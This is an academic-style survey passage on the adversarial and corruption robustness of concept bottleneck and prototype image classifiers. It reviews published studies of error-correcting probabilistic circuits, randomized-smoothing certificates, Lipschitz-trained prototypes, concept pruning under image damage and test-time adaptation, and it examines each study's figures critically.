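The defences so far try to keep the concept scores correct or the decision boundary far from the inputs. Another approach tolerates errors that an attacker causes in some concepts by using the others to compensate. It works like an error-correcting code, in which valid messages differ in so many places that a receiver can correct one or two errors.

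Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, do this for models that replace the linear head with a probabilistic circuit. The circuit is a learned model of how likely each class is for any combination of attributes. The standard version adds up over all the combinations a:

P(class | image) = Σₐ P(a | image) · P(class | a).

The circuit only averages probabilities, so the total change in the class probabilities can't exceed the total change in the probabilities of the combinations. A linear head with large weights has no such limit. Even with the circuit, an attacker can still shift most of the probability to a combination absent from the circuit's training data.

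Suppose only two signs exist, a no-entry sign (red, circle, slash) and an invented one (blue, square, arrow). An attacker alters an image of a no-entry sign so that the network gives blue a probability of 90%, while circle and slash each stay at 95%. The most likely combination is now (blue, circle, slash), with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81. If the circuit happens to give the invented sign 60% and the no-entry sign 40% for every combination that matches neither, the overall probabilities are 55% for the invented sign and 45% for the no-entry sign.

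The robust version that Chen and Zhao propose counts a combination towards a class if it differs from one of that class's usual combinations in at most r attributes, with

r = (D − 1) / 2, rounded down,

where D is the smallest number of attributes by which the usual combinations of any two classes differ. In the example D is 3, so r is 1. The combination (blue, circle, slash) now counts fully towards "no entry", which wins with 91%.

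All the models in the comparison were at least 98.5% accurate on clean images. In one task, the model had to add five handwritten digits, each treated as an attribute. When Chen and Zhao attacked one digit at a time with a pixel limit of 0.11, the robust circuit stayed above 80% accuracy, while the standard circuit fell below 40%. Both circuits were more robust than an ordinary CBM on the digits and on synthetic faces, but the robust circuit did no better than the standard one on the faces.

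The advantage shrank when the attacker went after more than r attributes. It also shrank on real traffic signs, even when the attacker targeted only one. Every diamond-shaped sign in that dataset is white, so the network had probably learned to use shape as a clue to colour, and an attack on either attribute damaged the other. Both circuits beat the CBM under weak attacks, but their lead faded as the attacks grew stronger. Adversarial training of the attribute predictor weakened these links and restored the advantage.

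These datasets suit the method well, because Chen and Zhao restricted the allowed combinations so that any two classes differed in at least three attributes. Two similar bird species might differ in only one or two, in which case r is 0 and the method can't correct anything. The attacker also targeted the attributes rather than the final class, and an attack through the whole model might do more damage.

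One of their tests shows that a model can be stable under attack and still be inaccurate. When they set r to 5 in the task with five digits, accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack, because every combination then counts towards every class and the image has no influence on the answer.

Spare concepts can also show that something is wrong. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) add a second output layer to a trained network and use it to check the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the layer predicts 45 concepts, one for each pair of classes. The concept "dog/cat", for example, stands for whatever dogs and cats share and other classes lack. The concept labels follow from the class labels, so they need no annotation. But the concepts have no real names, and people may not be able to recognise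 them, so they are concepts only in a loose sense.

If the network predicts "dog", the nine concepts that involve dogs should be present and the other 36 absent. The check rejects the prediction if too many concepts differ from this pattern (on CIFAR-10, even one). To make an image of a dog pass as a cat, an attacker has to change 16 of the 45 concepts, switching off eight that involve dogs and switching on eight that involve cats. Nanda and colleagues first tried attacks that targeted only the class.

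| Dataset | Clean images rejected | PGD attacks rejected | DeepFool attacks rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 99% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30% | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16% | 50% | 45% |

The check works well on the two datasets with ten classes, apart from DeepFool on CIFAR-10, but it misses about half of the attacks on CIFAR-100. It also rejects many correct predictions. On the clean clothing images, these made up 77% of all rejections and about 23% of all predictions. On CIFAR-10, though, people also found the rejected images harder, naming the right class 83% of the time, compared with 91% for the accepted ones.

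An attacker who knows about the check can attack the class and the concepts together. When Nanda and colleagues tried this, it required much larger changes to the image than attacking the class alone. The average change, measured as a straight-line distance over all the pixels, rose from 0.31 to 5.31 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.26 to 3.16 on the clothing images. People recognised 85% of the images altered this way, but did no better than guessing when the attack targeted only the class. Getting past a simpler check, which rejected predictions with low confidence, took changes almost ten times smaller. The size of the change in the joint attack varied greatly between images, with a standard deviation of 5.62 on CIFAR-10, so some images probably needed much less than the average.

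## Matched comparisons and certificates: when a concept layer makes the label more stable

An ordinary classifier and a concept bottleneck model usually differ in more than the concept layer. In Rasheed and colleagues' study, the features differed too. Sinha and colleagues did not test an ordinary network. A matched comparison uses the same backbone, images and perturbations for both models and changes only what comes after the backbone.

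In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM built on the same network. They counted how often a perturbation changed each model's label, using only images to which both models originally gave the same label. This restriction removes the difference in clean accuracy that complicated Rasheed and colleagues' results on birds.

The concept layer and head of a post-hoc CBM are both linear, so together they form another linear classifier on the backbone's features, restricted to the directions the concepts cover. This restriction can make the label more or less stable. Suppose a photograph has features (z₁, z₂) = (1, 0.5), and the ordinary head computes the hawk's lead over the crane as 2z₁ + z₂ = 2.5. The bottleneck has a single concept, which depends only on z₁, and computes the lead as 2z₁ = 2.

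| Features after the perturbation | Ordinary lead | Bottleneck lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −2.5) | −0.5, label changes | 2, label stays |
| (−0.1, 1) | 0.8, label stays | −0.2, label changes |

The bottleneck model is more stable only if perturbations mostly move the features in directions that its concepts ignore.

### Perturbing images through a generator

Zhang and colleagues alter the latent code, the list of random numbers that an image generator network turns into a picture, rather than the pixels. They insert an autoencoder into the generator, using the design by Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*. The encoder turns the generator's internal features into concept scores, the decoder turns the scores back into features, and the rest of the generator produces the image from those features.

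Each concept has one score for "present" and one for "absent", and swapping the two flips the concept. If the scores for "black wing" are 3 and −1, the swap makes them −1 and 3, and the generator produces a new bird image. During training, a separate classifier checks whether the edited image shows the new value.

This gives two kinds of perturbation. A geometric perturbation adds random noise of size ε to the latent code, which changes the whole image a little. A semantic perturbation flips τ randomly chosen concepts. Zhang and colleagues report three measures:

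- The **prediction flip rate** is the share of images whose predicted class changes.
- The **concept flip rate** is the average number of the generator's concepts that change. For a semantic perturbation it equals τ by definition.
- **Decision function sensitivity** is the average straight-line distance between the bottleneck model's own concept scores before and after the perturbation. It applies only to the bottleneck model.

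A swap often fails to produce the intended concept. Kulkarni and colleagues found that, with a high-resolution generator of bird images, swaps produced the concept in only 10.5% of images that lacked it. They also warn that an edit can change other features. For example, adding a smile to a face may also change the hair. Zhang and colleagues trained their own version with 15 bird concepts, so their rate may be different. But they count a concept as flipped when its scores change, whether or not the change is visible in the image.

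### Random noise and random concept flips

On CUB, the bottleneck model's label changed more often than the ordinary network's at all nine settings.

| Perturbation | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model | Difference (points) | Adjusted p-value | Concepts flipped | Decision function sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 ± 2.4 | 0.098 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
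| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 4.4 ± 2.3 | 0.086 | 0.8 | 1.59 |
| Noise, ε = 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 2.0 ± 1.2 | 0.098 | 2.1 | 3.26 |
| Noise, ε = 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 0.098 | 3.2 | 4.08 |
| Noise, ε = 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.098 | 4.1 | 4.84 |
| 1 concept | 42.7% | 45.0% | 2.3 ± 1.5 | 0.098 | 1 | 1.87 |
| 2 concepts | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.8 ± 1.3 | 0.073 | 2 | 2.57 |
| 5 concepts | 77.7% | 80.1% | 2.3 ± 0.8 | 0.032 | 5 | 3.61 |
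| 10 concepts | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 0.098 | 10 | 4.46 |

(The differences come from the paper's paired tests and don't always match the two columns before them exactly.)

The figures after ± are standard deviations over five random sets of 200 images. Tested individually, all nine differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. Running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive, however, and after correcting for this, only the difference at five flipped concepts remains significant.

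Even the corrected p-values are probably too low, because the five sets can share images and so are not independent measurements. The sets also measure only how much the result depends on the choice of images. A second training run of the bottleneck model might shift the flip rates by a few points in either direction. The consistent sign of the difference suggests a small disadvantage for this particular bottleneck model, and there is no evidence of an advantage.

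A changed label isn't always a mistake. If 10 of a bird's 15 concepts are flipped, it may look like a different species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. Zhang and colleagues have no correct labels for the altered images, so the flip rate includes both justified changes and errors.

The sensitivity of the decision function predicts label changes better than the number of flipped concepts does. Noise at ε = 0.3 and two deliberate flips both change about two of the generator's concepts, but the noise moves the bottleneck model's scores further (3.26 versus 2.57) and changes its label more often (76.6% versus 60.9%). Flipping a concept that the head hardly uses is unlikely to change the label.

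RIVAL-10 has ten very different classes, which made it too easy to show a difference between the models. Noise changed at most 0.02% of either model's labels. Even with 10 of the 18 concepts flipped, the share changed was 6.2% for the ordinary network and 6.1% for the bottleneck model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a prototype model, on a separate set of generated bird images. It too was less stable than the ordinary network. At a noise level of 0.1, 44.0% of its labels changed, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network.

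### Direct attacks

Zhang and colleagues also ran an automatically tuned version of PGD through the generator and classifier together, altering either the latent code or the generator's concept scores. The table gives the share of bird images that kept their label.

| What the attacker alters | Limit | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
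| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept scores | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept scores | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck model was more robust to attacks on the latent code and less robust to attacks on the concepts. The paper gives no error margins, but its figures are in steps of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 images. If so, chance could easily explain the 3-point gap and might explain the 8-point gap, but the gaps of 11.5 and 15.5 points are probably real.

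The advantage in latent space doesn't contradict the results for random noise. An image can have many directions in which a moderate step changes the label and still be fairly far from the nearest boundary. The effect of random noise depends on how many such directions there are, while the effect of an attack depends on the distance to the nearest boundary.

Zhang and colleagues take the weakness in concept space as a sign that a concept layer gives attackers a new way to attack the model, but their experiment doesn't quite show that. The attacker edits the generator's concepts, and both classifiers then receive an ordinary image, so the attacker never changes the bottleneck model's own scores directly. A simpler explanation is that a classifier that relies on concepts reacts more strongly when the concepts in the image change, which is partly what its builders want.

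The study therefore supports the view that Rasheed and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues measured different things, but it doesn't test their results directly. It includes no pixel attacks, uses only generated images, and adds its bottlenecks post hoc to a frozen backbone. In a jointly trained model, learning the concepts also changes the backbone, which could change the outcome.

### Similar classes and longer concept lists

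Zhang and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding ImageNet classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. With ten similar classes added and noise at ε = 0.3, the ordinary ResNet-50 changed 8.0% of its labels and the bottleneck model changed 6.1%. With ten dissimilar classes, both rates were below 1%. They conclude that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when the classes resemble one another.

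Results in the paper's appendix undermine this advice. Repeating the test with ten similar classes on another backbone, DenseNet-161, reversed the order. The ordinary network changed 6.7% of its labels and the bottleneck model changed about 10%. With ten flipped concepts, the rates were 14.1% and 22.2%. CUB doesn't fit the advice either, since its classes are 200 kinds of bird and the bottleneck model did slightly worse there.

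They also varied the number of concepts on the original ten classes, using a language model to suggest new ones.

| Concepts available | Ordinary network, 10 flipped | Bottleneck model, 10 flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 5.8% ± 0.5 | 5.7% ± 0.5 |
| 27 | 9.4% ± 1.0 | 9.3% ± 0.9 |
| 36 | 2.7% ± 0.2 | 3.1% ± 0.2 |

The ordinary network doesn't use concepts, yet its flip rate varies more than threefold. This variation must come from the generator, whose edits depend on which concepts it has. Only the comparison within each row measures the effect of the concept layer. The models are almost equal there, though the bottleneck does slightly worse at 36 concepts.

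### Randomized smoothing

A certificate guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label, whereas a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. Zhang and colleagues compute their certificates with the method from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

Smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common class. If that class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the vote can't change for any perturbation shorter than

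R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. R is the certified radius.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies of a hawk photograph "hawk" and the other 100 "crane". If these are the true shares, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. But the 1,000 copies are a sample, so the true share of "hawk" labels might be lower. With 99.9% confidence it is at least about 0.87, which lowers the radius to 0.56. For comparison, a perturbation of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

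The proof asks how bad the original classifier could possibly be, given its votes. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst classifier is one whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the shift, because the cloud then loses hawk votes as fast as possible. With two classes, a shift of length s leaves a hawk share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ),

where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹. In the example with a share of 0.9, a shift of 0.5 leaves 61% of the votes for "hawk", and a shift of 0.64 leaves exactly half.

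This argument applies to any original classifier, whether it has a concept layer or is completely opaque. The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, so a concept layer can enlarge the radius only by making the votes more unanimous. The noise also lowers accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a model that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with a model that was 44% accurate without an attack.

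Zhang and colleagues add the noise to the latent code, so their certificates cover changes to the code. They don't protect a photograph against an attacker who alters its pixels, since the generator may be unable to produce the altered picture. On CUB the results were:

| σ | Smoothed label correct, ordinary | Smoothed label correct, bottleneck | Average radius, ordinary | Average radius, bottleneck |
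| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.3 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.126 | 0.118 |

"Correct" means that the vote matched the label both models gave to the original image. The averages leave out images on which the vote was wrong or too close to decide, which makes the higher noise levels look better than they are. If those images count as having a radius of zero, the ordinary network does best at σ = 0.1, with an average radius of 0.084, compared with 0.071 for the bottleneck model.

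On RIVAL-10, both models had an average radius of 0.246 at σ = 0.1. This agreement is weak evidence about the models' robustness because the number of samples limits the radius. With 1,000 copies and ten classes, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 2.5σ, and both models were at that limit.

Smoothing also helped against the direct attacks. At the larger limit in latent space, it raised the share of labels that survived from 8% to 16.5% for the ordinary network and from 23.5% to 33.5% for the bottleneck model.

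### Certificates for flipped concepts

Each concept is either on or off, so Gaussian noise doesn't suit it. Zhang and colleagues instead flip each of the generator's concepts with probability ρ, generate an image and classify it, then take a vote over many such images. The certificate gives the number of concepts an attacker could flip without changing the vote's result. They adapt the certificate from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019).

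Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the attacker flips "curved beak". Before the attack, 80% of the random copies have the original beak and 20% have the flipped one. The attack reverses these proportions. In the worst case, the votes for "hawk" came mainly from copies with the original beak, which are now rarer. If "hawk" had 95% of the votes, at most 80 percentage points came from those copies, and they shrink to 20. The other 15 points came from copies with the flipped beak, which are now four times as common, so they grow to 60. "Hawk" therefore keeps at least 80% of the votes, and the label is safe against this flip.

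With 85% of the votes, the same calculation gives 20 + 4 × 5 = 40%, which isn't enough. The break-even point is 87.5% for one flip and about 96.9% for two.

On CUB almost no image passed. The average certified number of flips was between 0.001 and 0.009 for both models, so we can't tell from these certificates which is more robust. On RIVAL-10 at ρ = 0.05, both models were certified for exactly one flip, again the most that 1,000 samples allow. With five similar classes added and ρ = 0.1, the bottleneck model's smoothed label was correct slightly more often (91.3% against 88.3%), but the certified numbers of flips were nearly equal (0.934 and 0.930).

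### Certifying the explanation instead of the label

In *Towards Automating Model Explanations with Certified Robustness Guarantees*, Huai, Liu and colleagues (2022) aimed instead to guarantee that the most important concepts in an explanation stay the same. Their model, AutoRMI, compresses an image into a short code and compares the code with learned prototypes, which serve as its concepts. A second network gives each prototype an importance score, and the model predicts the class from the similarities and the importance scores.

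The certificate uses interval arithmetic. It replaces each input value by a range, such as 0.7 to 0.9, and works out the range of every value in the next layer, and so on to the importance scores. For a linear layer with weights W and offset b,

new midpoint = W · midpoint + b, and new half-width = |W| · half-width.

The explanation is certified if the lowest possible score among the top k concepts is at least as high as the highest possible score among the rest.

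In an invented example with inputs x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, concept A has importance 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.4 and concept B has importance x₁ + x₂ = 1.0. If each input can change by up to 0.05, A stays between 1.25 and 1.55 and B between 0.9 and 1.1, so A is certain to rank higher. If each can change by up to 0.1, the ranges become 1.1 to 1.7 and 0.8 to 1.2, and the certificate fails because they overlap. A still ranks higher, though, because its lead over B is x₁ − 2x₂, which can't fall below 0.1. The method can fail to certify a stable ranking because it calculates each interval separately, without accounting for the inputs the two scores share.

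During training, AutoRMI adds a penalty whenever the ranges overlap. Huai and colleagues then attacked the explanations and measured how many of the top concepts stayed on top.

| Images and attack limit | With the penalty | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, 0.5 | 0.89 ± 0.08 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |
| Handwritten digits, 1.0 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| Faces, 0.5 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.69 ± 0.09 |
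| Faces, 1.0 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.08 |

Both versions have the same prototypes and equally interpretable designs, so any gain comes from the penalty. On the face images, the gain is smaller than the spread of the results. The table also reports only the outcome of particular attacks, while a user would need to know the share of explanations that the certificate covers. It is unclear whether the intervals start at the pixels, because the paper describes the importance network as receiving the compressed code but begins the calculation with the image.

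Even a valid certificate of this kind does not protect the label. An attacker could change the similarities without changing the order of the importance scores, and the class might change as a result. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies saliency maps instead, treating the map as a label for every pixel and smoothing each label. This method works for classifiers without concepts.

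### Prototypes and a limit on stretching

A classifier that chooses the nearest prototype has a certificate built into its geometry. Let d⁺ be the distance from an image's feature vector to the nearest prototype of the right class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the feature vector by a length t changes each distance by at most t, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2t. The label is therefore safe up to

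margin = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2.

This protects only against changes to the features. To cover changes to the pixels, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, 2026) uses the same link as Sridhar. If the network magnifies no change by more than a factor L, called a Lipschitz constant, the label stays the same under any pixel change of size up to margin / L. With distances of 1 and 3, the margin is 1, so the guaranteed radius is 0.5 if L is 2 and 0.05 if L is 20.

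A small L doesn't guarantee a large radius by itself. Dividing all the network's features by ten divides both L and the margin by ten, so the radius stays the same.

To encourage a small L, Khalid and Paaßen add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if the features move more than L times as far as the pixels. This penalty doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. In a longer paper from the same group, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Khan, Gehring and Paaßen found that 25% of pairs of original and noisy images still broke the limit on handwritten digits and 95% on CIFAR-10. They therefore describe the robustness as empirical rather than certified.

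Random noise is also a weak test of stretching. A network might magnify changes to a digit image tenfold in one direction and ignore the other 783. Random noise typically has only about 1/28 of its length in that direction, so the features move about 0.36 times as far as the pixels. The network would pass a test with L = 1, but an attacker who knows the direction can move the features 10 times as far as the pixels.

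Khan and colleagues tested the prototypes and the penalty separately, using three heads on the same features: an ordinary linear head, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest possible gap, and a head that compared the image with a single prototype per class. The table shows how large a perturbation the C&W attack needed, on average, to change the label of a handwritten digit.

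| Head | Ordinary features | Features trained with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| SVM | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| Prototypes | 1.57 | 2.93 |

On digits, both components help, and they help most when combined. Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.2, the model with both was still about 53% accurate, while the accuracy of every model without the penalty fell to almost zero.

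The penalty did much less on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the prototype model needed a perturbation of 0.194 with or without it. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the perturbation needed rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs, and clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. The prototype models needed clearly larger perturbations than the linear heads on both datasets. But under PGD on Imagenette, the most robust model over most of the useful range was the SVM with the penalty, which has no prototypes to show a user.

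Khalid and Paaßen's original results warrant some caution. Khalid and Paaßen used L = 1 and a single-step attack, and reported that prototypes with the penalty beat every other combination. Khan and colleagues later found that the penalty is practically inactive at any L above about 0.7. They also say that in preliminary runs with L = 1 they had mistakenly included the penalty in the quantity the attacker tries to increase, which misdirected the attack and made the models look much more robust than they were.

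The prototype head contributes only its distances to the proof, so the proof would still hold if the prototypes were meaningless to people. The step from features to pixels works for any head with a known margin. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for another kind of prototype model and note that it extends to shallow radial basis function classifiers, an older family that also decides by distance to stored points.

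## Image corruptions and misleading backgrounds

A concept layer should help against both corruptions and misleading backgrounds if the concept predictor filters out whatever is irrelevant to the concepts. For example, whether a wing is striped doesn't depend on image noise or the background.

### Features, concepts and classes under corruption

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* tests DCBM, the label-free CBM and the post-hoc CBM on corrupted images. (This paper's Zhang and colleagues are a different group from the one that ran the matched comparisons with generated images.) All three models use the same CLIP encoder, and their concept layers and heads were trained only on clean images. The test covers ten kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog come from a standard benchmark. The other six imitate faulty sensors and blocked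 lenses, for example with dead pixels, missing scan lines or dust.

Zhang and colleagues ran a clean and a damaged version of every image through each model and compared the results at three stages. The table gives averages over the ten kinds of damage at the greatest strength. Feature similarity is the cosine similarity between the two sets of CLIP features, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Overlap is the number of concepts in both top-five lists divided by the number in at least one of them.

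| Model and dataset | Feature similarity | Images whose top concept changes | Overlap of top five | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 91% | 0.08 | 70% | 27% |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 83% | 0.16 | 75% | 35% |
| Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 82% | 0.16 | 72% | 32% |
| DCBM, CUB | 0.73 | 100% | 0.00 | 76% | 16% |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 0.73 | 94% | 0.10 | 75% | 23% |
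| Post-hoc CBM, CUB | 0.73 | 89% | 0.16 | 78% | 29% |

Gaussian noise reduced accuracy on ImageNet the most, to 5% to 9%, and masking one large patch reduced it the least, to 47% to 54%. The ten kinds of corruption are not equally severe at equal strengths, so these results don't show that noise is always worse than a blocked lens.

Image corruption changes the explanation more readily than the label. When the mask covered only 2% of an ImageNet picture, the label-free model lost about 3 points of accuracy, but its top concept changed in 48% of images. On CIFAR-10, medium-strength fog lowered DCBM's accuracy from 95% to 91% and changed the top concept in 78% of images. Some of these changes are probably harmless, since two concepts that mean nearly the same thing can swap places. Even so, a correct label gives users little reason to assume that the explanation is unchanged.

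### Small shifts and large effects

All three models standardise each concept score before passing it to the head:

standardised score = (score − average on clean images) / spread on clean images.

DCBM rescales its 2,048 ImageNet scores to add up to 1, so a typical score is about 0.0005, and it varies between clean images by only a few hundred-thousandths.

In one example, random dead pixels lowered the top concept's score for a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The spread of that concept's scores is 0.00003, so the standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The concept then contributed much less to the correct class, and the model predicted "American egret", another white bird. Motion blur reordered the concepts for the same photograph as visibly, but with the new contributions the model still predicted "cockatoo".

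A monitor that tracked only the overall size of DCBM's raw scores would miss this, because the list of scores changed by less than 0.1% even at the greatest strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the order of the concepts instead, but they have not tested such a monitor in use.

Leaving out the standardisation would probably not make the model more robust, because the head would need weights about 30,000 times larger to use differences of 0.00003, and these would magnify the damage just as much. The label-free and post-hoc models don't rescale their scores to add up to 1, and their top concepts still changed in more than 80% of images.

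Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage shows mainly in the concept scores, because the CLIP features keep roughly the same direction. But a cosine similarity of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, which is not a small change. They also say that their measurements don't show how much accuracy is lost at each stage. Comparing against classifiers that use the same features without a concept layer gives a better idea of this loss. The table shows accuracy at medium corruption strength and the effect of pruning, a repair that removes the concepts that react most to damage.

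| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | Damaged, after pruning | CUB, clean | CUB, damaged | Damaged, after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 46.4% | 75.8% | 35.1% | 44.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 54.3% | 75.1% | 39.7% | 42.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 50.4% | 77.7% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| CLIP with class names only | 68.3% | 50.7% | – | 55.4% | 41.0% | – |
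| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | – | 81.4% | 59.1% | – |

The linear probe, a plain linear classifier on the CLIP features, beats every concept model on both clean and damaged images. On ImageNet, the probe loses 23 points when the images are damaged and the concept models lose 22 to 25, so nearly all of that loss must come from the damaged features. On CUB, the probe loses 22 points and the concept models lose 27, 35 and 41, so the concept layers do seem to increase the loss there. The concepts show no sign of filtering out the damage on either dataset.

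### Removing the fragile concepts

Corruption does not move all concepts equally. Zhang and colleagues measure the shift of concept k as

dₖ = average of |score of concept k on the damaged image − its score on the clean image|,

taken over images, kinds of damage and strengths. Most of DCBM's concepts on ImageNet have a shift near 0.05, and the most fragile reach about 0.12. To prune a model, they delete the concepts with the largest shifts and train a new head on clean images.

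On ImageNet, keeping 59% to 78% of the concepts worked best. This raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.7 to 1.3 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.5 points. The gains were larger on CUB, where DCBM gained 9.5 points with a quarter of its concepts and lost half a point on clean images. The post-hoc CBM gained 1.8 points on corrupted images and lost 1.6 on clean ones. Keeping a random subset of the same size never helped, so having fewer concepts does not in itself make a model more robust.

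Builders can measure the shifts only for the kinds of damage they think to simulate. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out one kind at a time when ranking the concepts, then tested the pruned model on the omitted kind. Accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower than when the ranking included every kind, and still higher than without pruning. This is encouraging, but all the damage was synthetic and every model used the same encoder.

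DCBM's concepts come from crops of training images, so it is possible to see what the fragile ones have in common. The stable concepts tend to be large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones are thin, low-resolution slivers. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the crops behind some stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side, the typical shift rose from 0.044 to 0.106. Discarding small crops at the start could therefore give part of the benefit. But it may make explanations less informative, because a crop of a whole bird reveals less about why the model predicted a species than a crop of its beak.

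### Adapting the concept layer after deployment

Pruning has to happen before the model goes into use, whereas test-time adaptation adjusts the model to new images as they arrive. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, do this for concept bottlenecks on top of large pretrained encoders. They too found that concept-based predictions were often no more robust than predictions made directly from the features.

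Their analysis separates two kinds of change. Noise or blur should not change the concept scores, so if the scores move, the concept layer is at fault. Replacing water with land behind a bird should change the "water" score but not the predicted species, so the head is at fault if the prediction changes. Adjusting the existing parts cannot fix a third failure, in which the listed concepts contain too little information to classify the new images.

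The method, CONDA, has a step for each of these problems and uses only unlabelled new images:

- It moves the concept vectors until the scores for each class are distributed much as they were on the training images. If fog lowers the "striped wing" score of every woodpecker, for example, a new direction for "striped wing" might restore it.
- It adjusts the head. This requires class labels, which the new images lack, so the pretrained model supplies provisional ones, as Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025) explain in *CONDA*, a poster on the same work.
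- It adds new concept vectors C′ with their own linear head W′, so that the class scores become (W · C · f(x) + b) + (W′ · C′ · f(x) + b′).

A penalty discourages the new concepts from duplicating the old ones. Choi and colleagues report that adaptation raised accuracy by up to 28% and made the concept model as accurate as classifiers without a concept layer.

The provisional labels are a weak point because the adapted head can learn the pretrained model's mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' test on damaged bird images, CLIP using only class names classified 41.0% of images correctly, compared with 50.8% for the unadapted post-hoc CBM. Labels from the less accurate model could make the CBM worse. Adaptation also means that concept names may no longer fit. After the vector for "striped wing" has been changed, nothing in this procedure guarantees that it still detects striped wings.

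### Birds on new backgrounds

The earliest evidence that concepts protect against misleading backgrounds comes from a 2020 experiment by Koh and colleagues. To build their TravelingBirds dataset, they cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto other scenes, giving each species its own type of background. In training, every black-billed cuckoo might be on a forest path. For the test they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoos might now be in a coffee shop.

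| Model | Wrong species, ordinary CUB | Wrong species, TravelingBirds | Wrong concepts, ordinary CUB | Wrong concepts, TravelingBirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The concept models' error rate was 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, but they still got about half of the birds wrong. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts, which weakens the link between a concept and any one background.

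This explanation needs a qualification, because the background still determines every concept in the training data. The type of place identifies the species, and all birds of a species have the same concept labels. If 40 species have striped wings, a network could predict "striped wing" perfectly in training by memorising 40 types of place, although recognising the stripes is easier to learn. The concept error roughly doubled on TravelingBirds, which suggests that the networks relied on the background to some extent, but pasted birds may also be harder to recognise.

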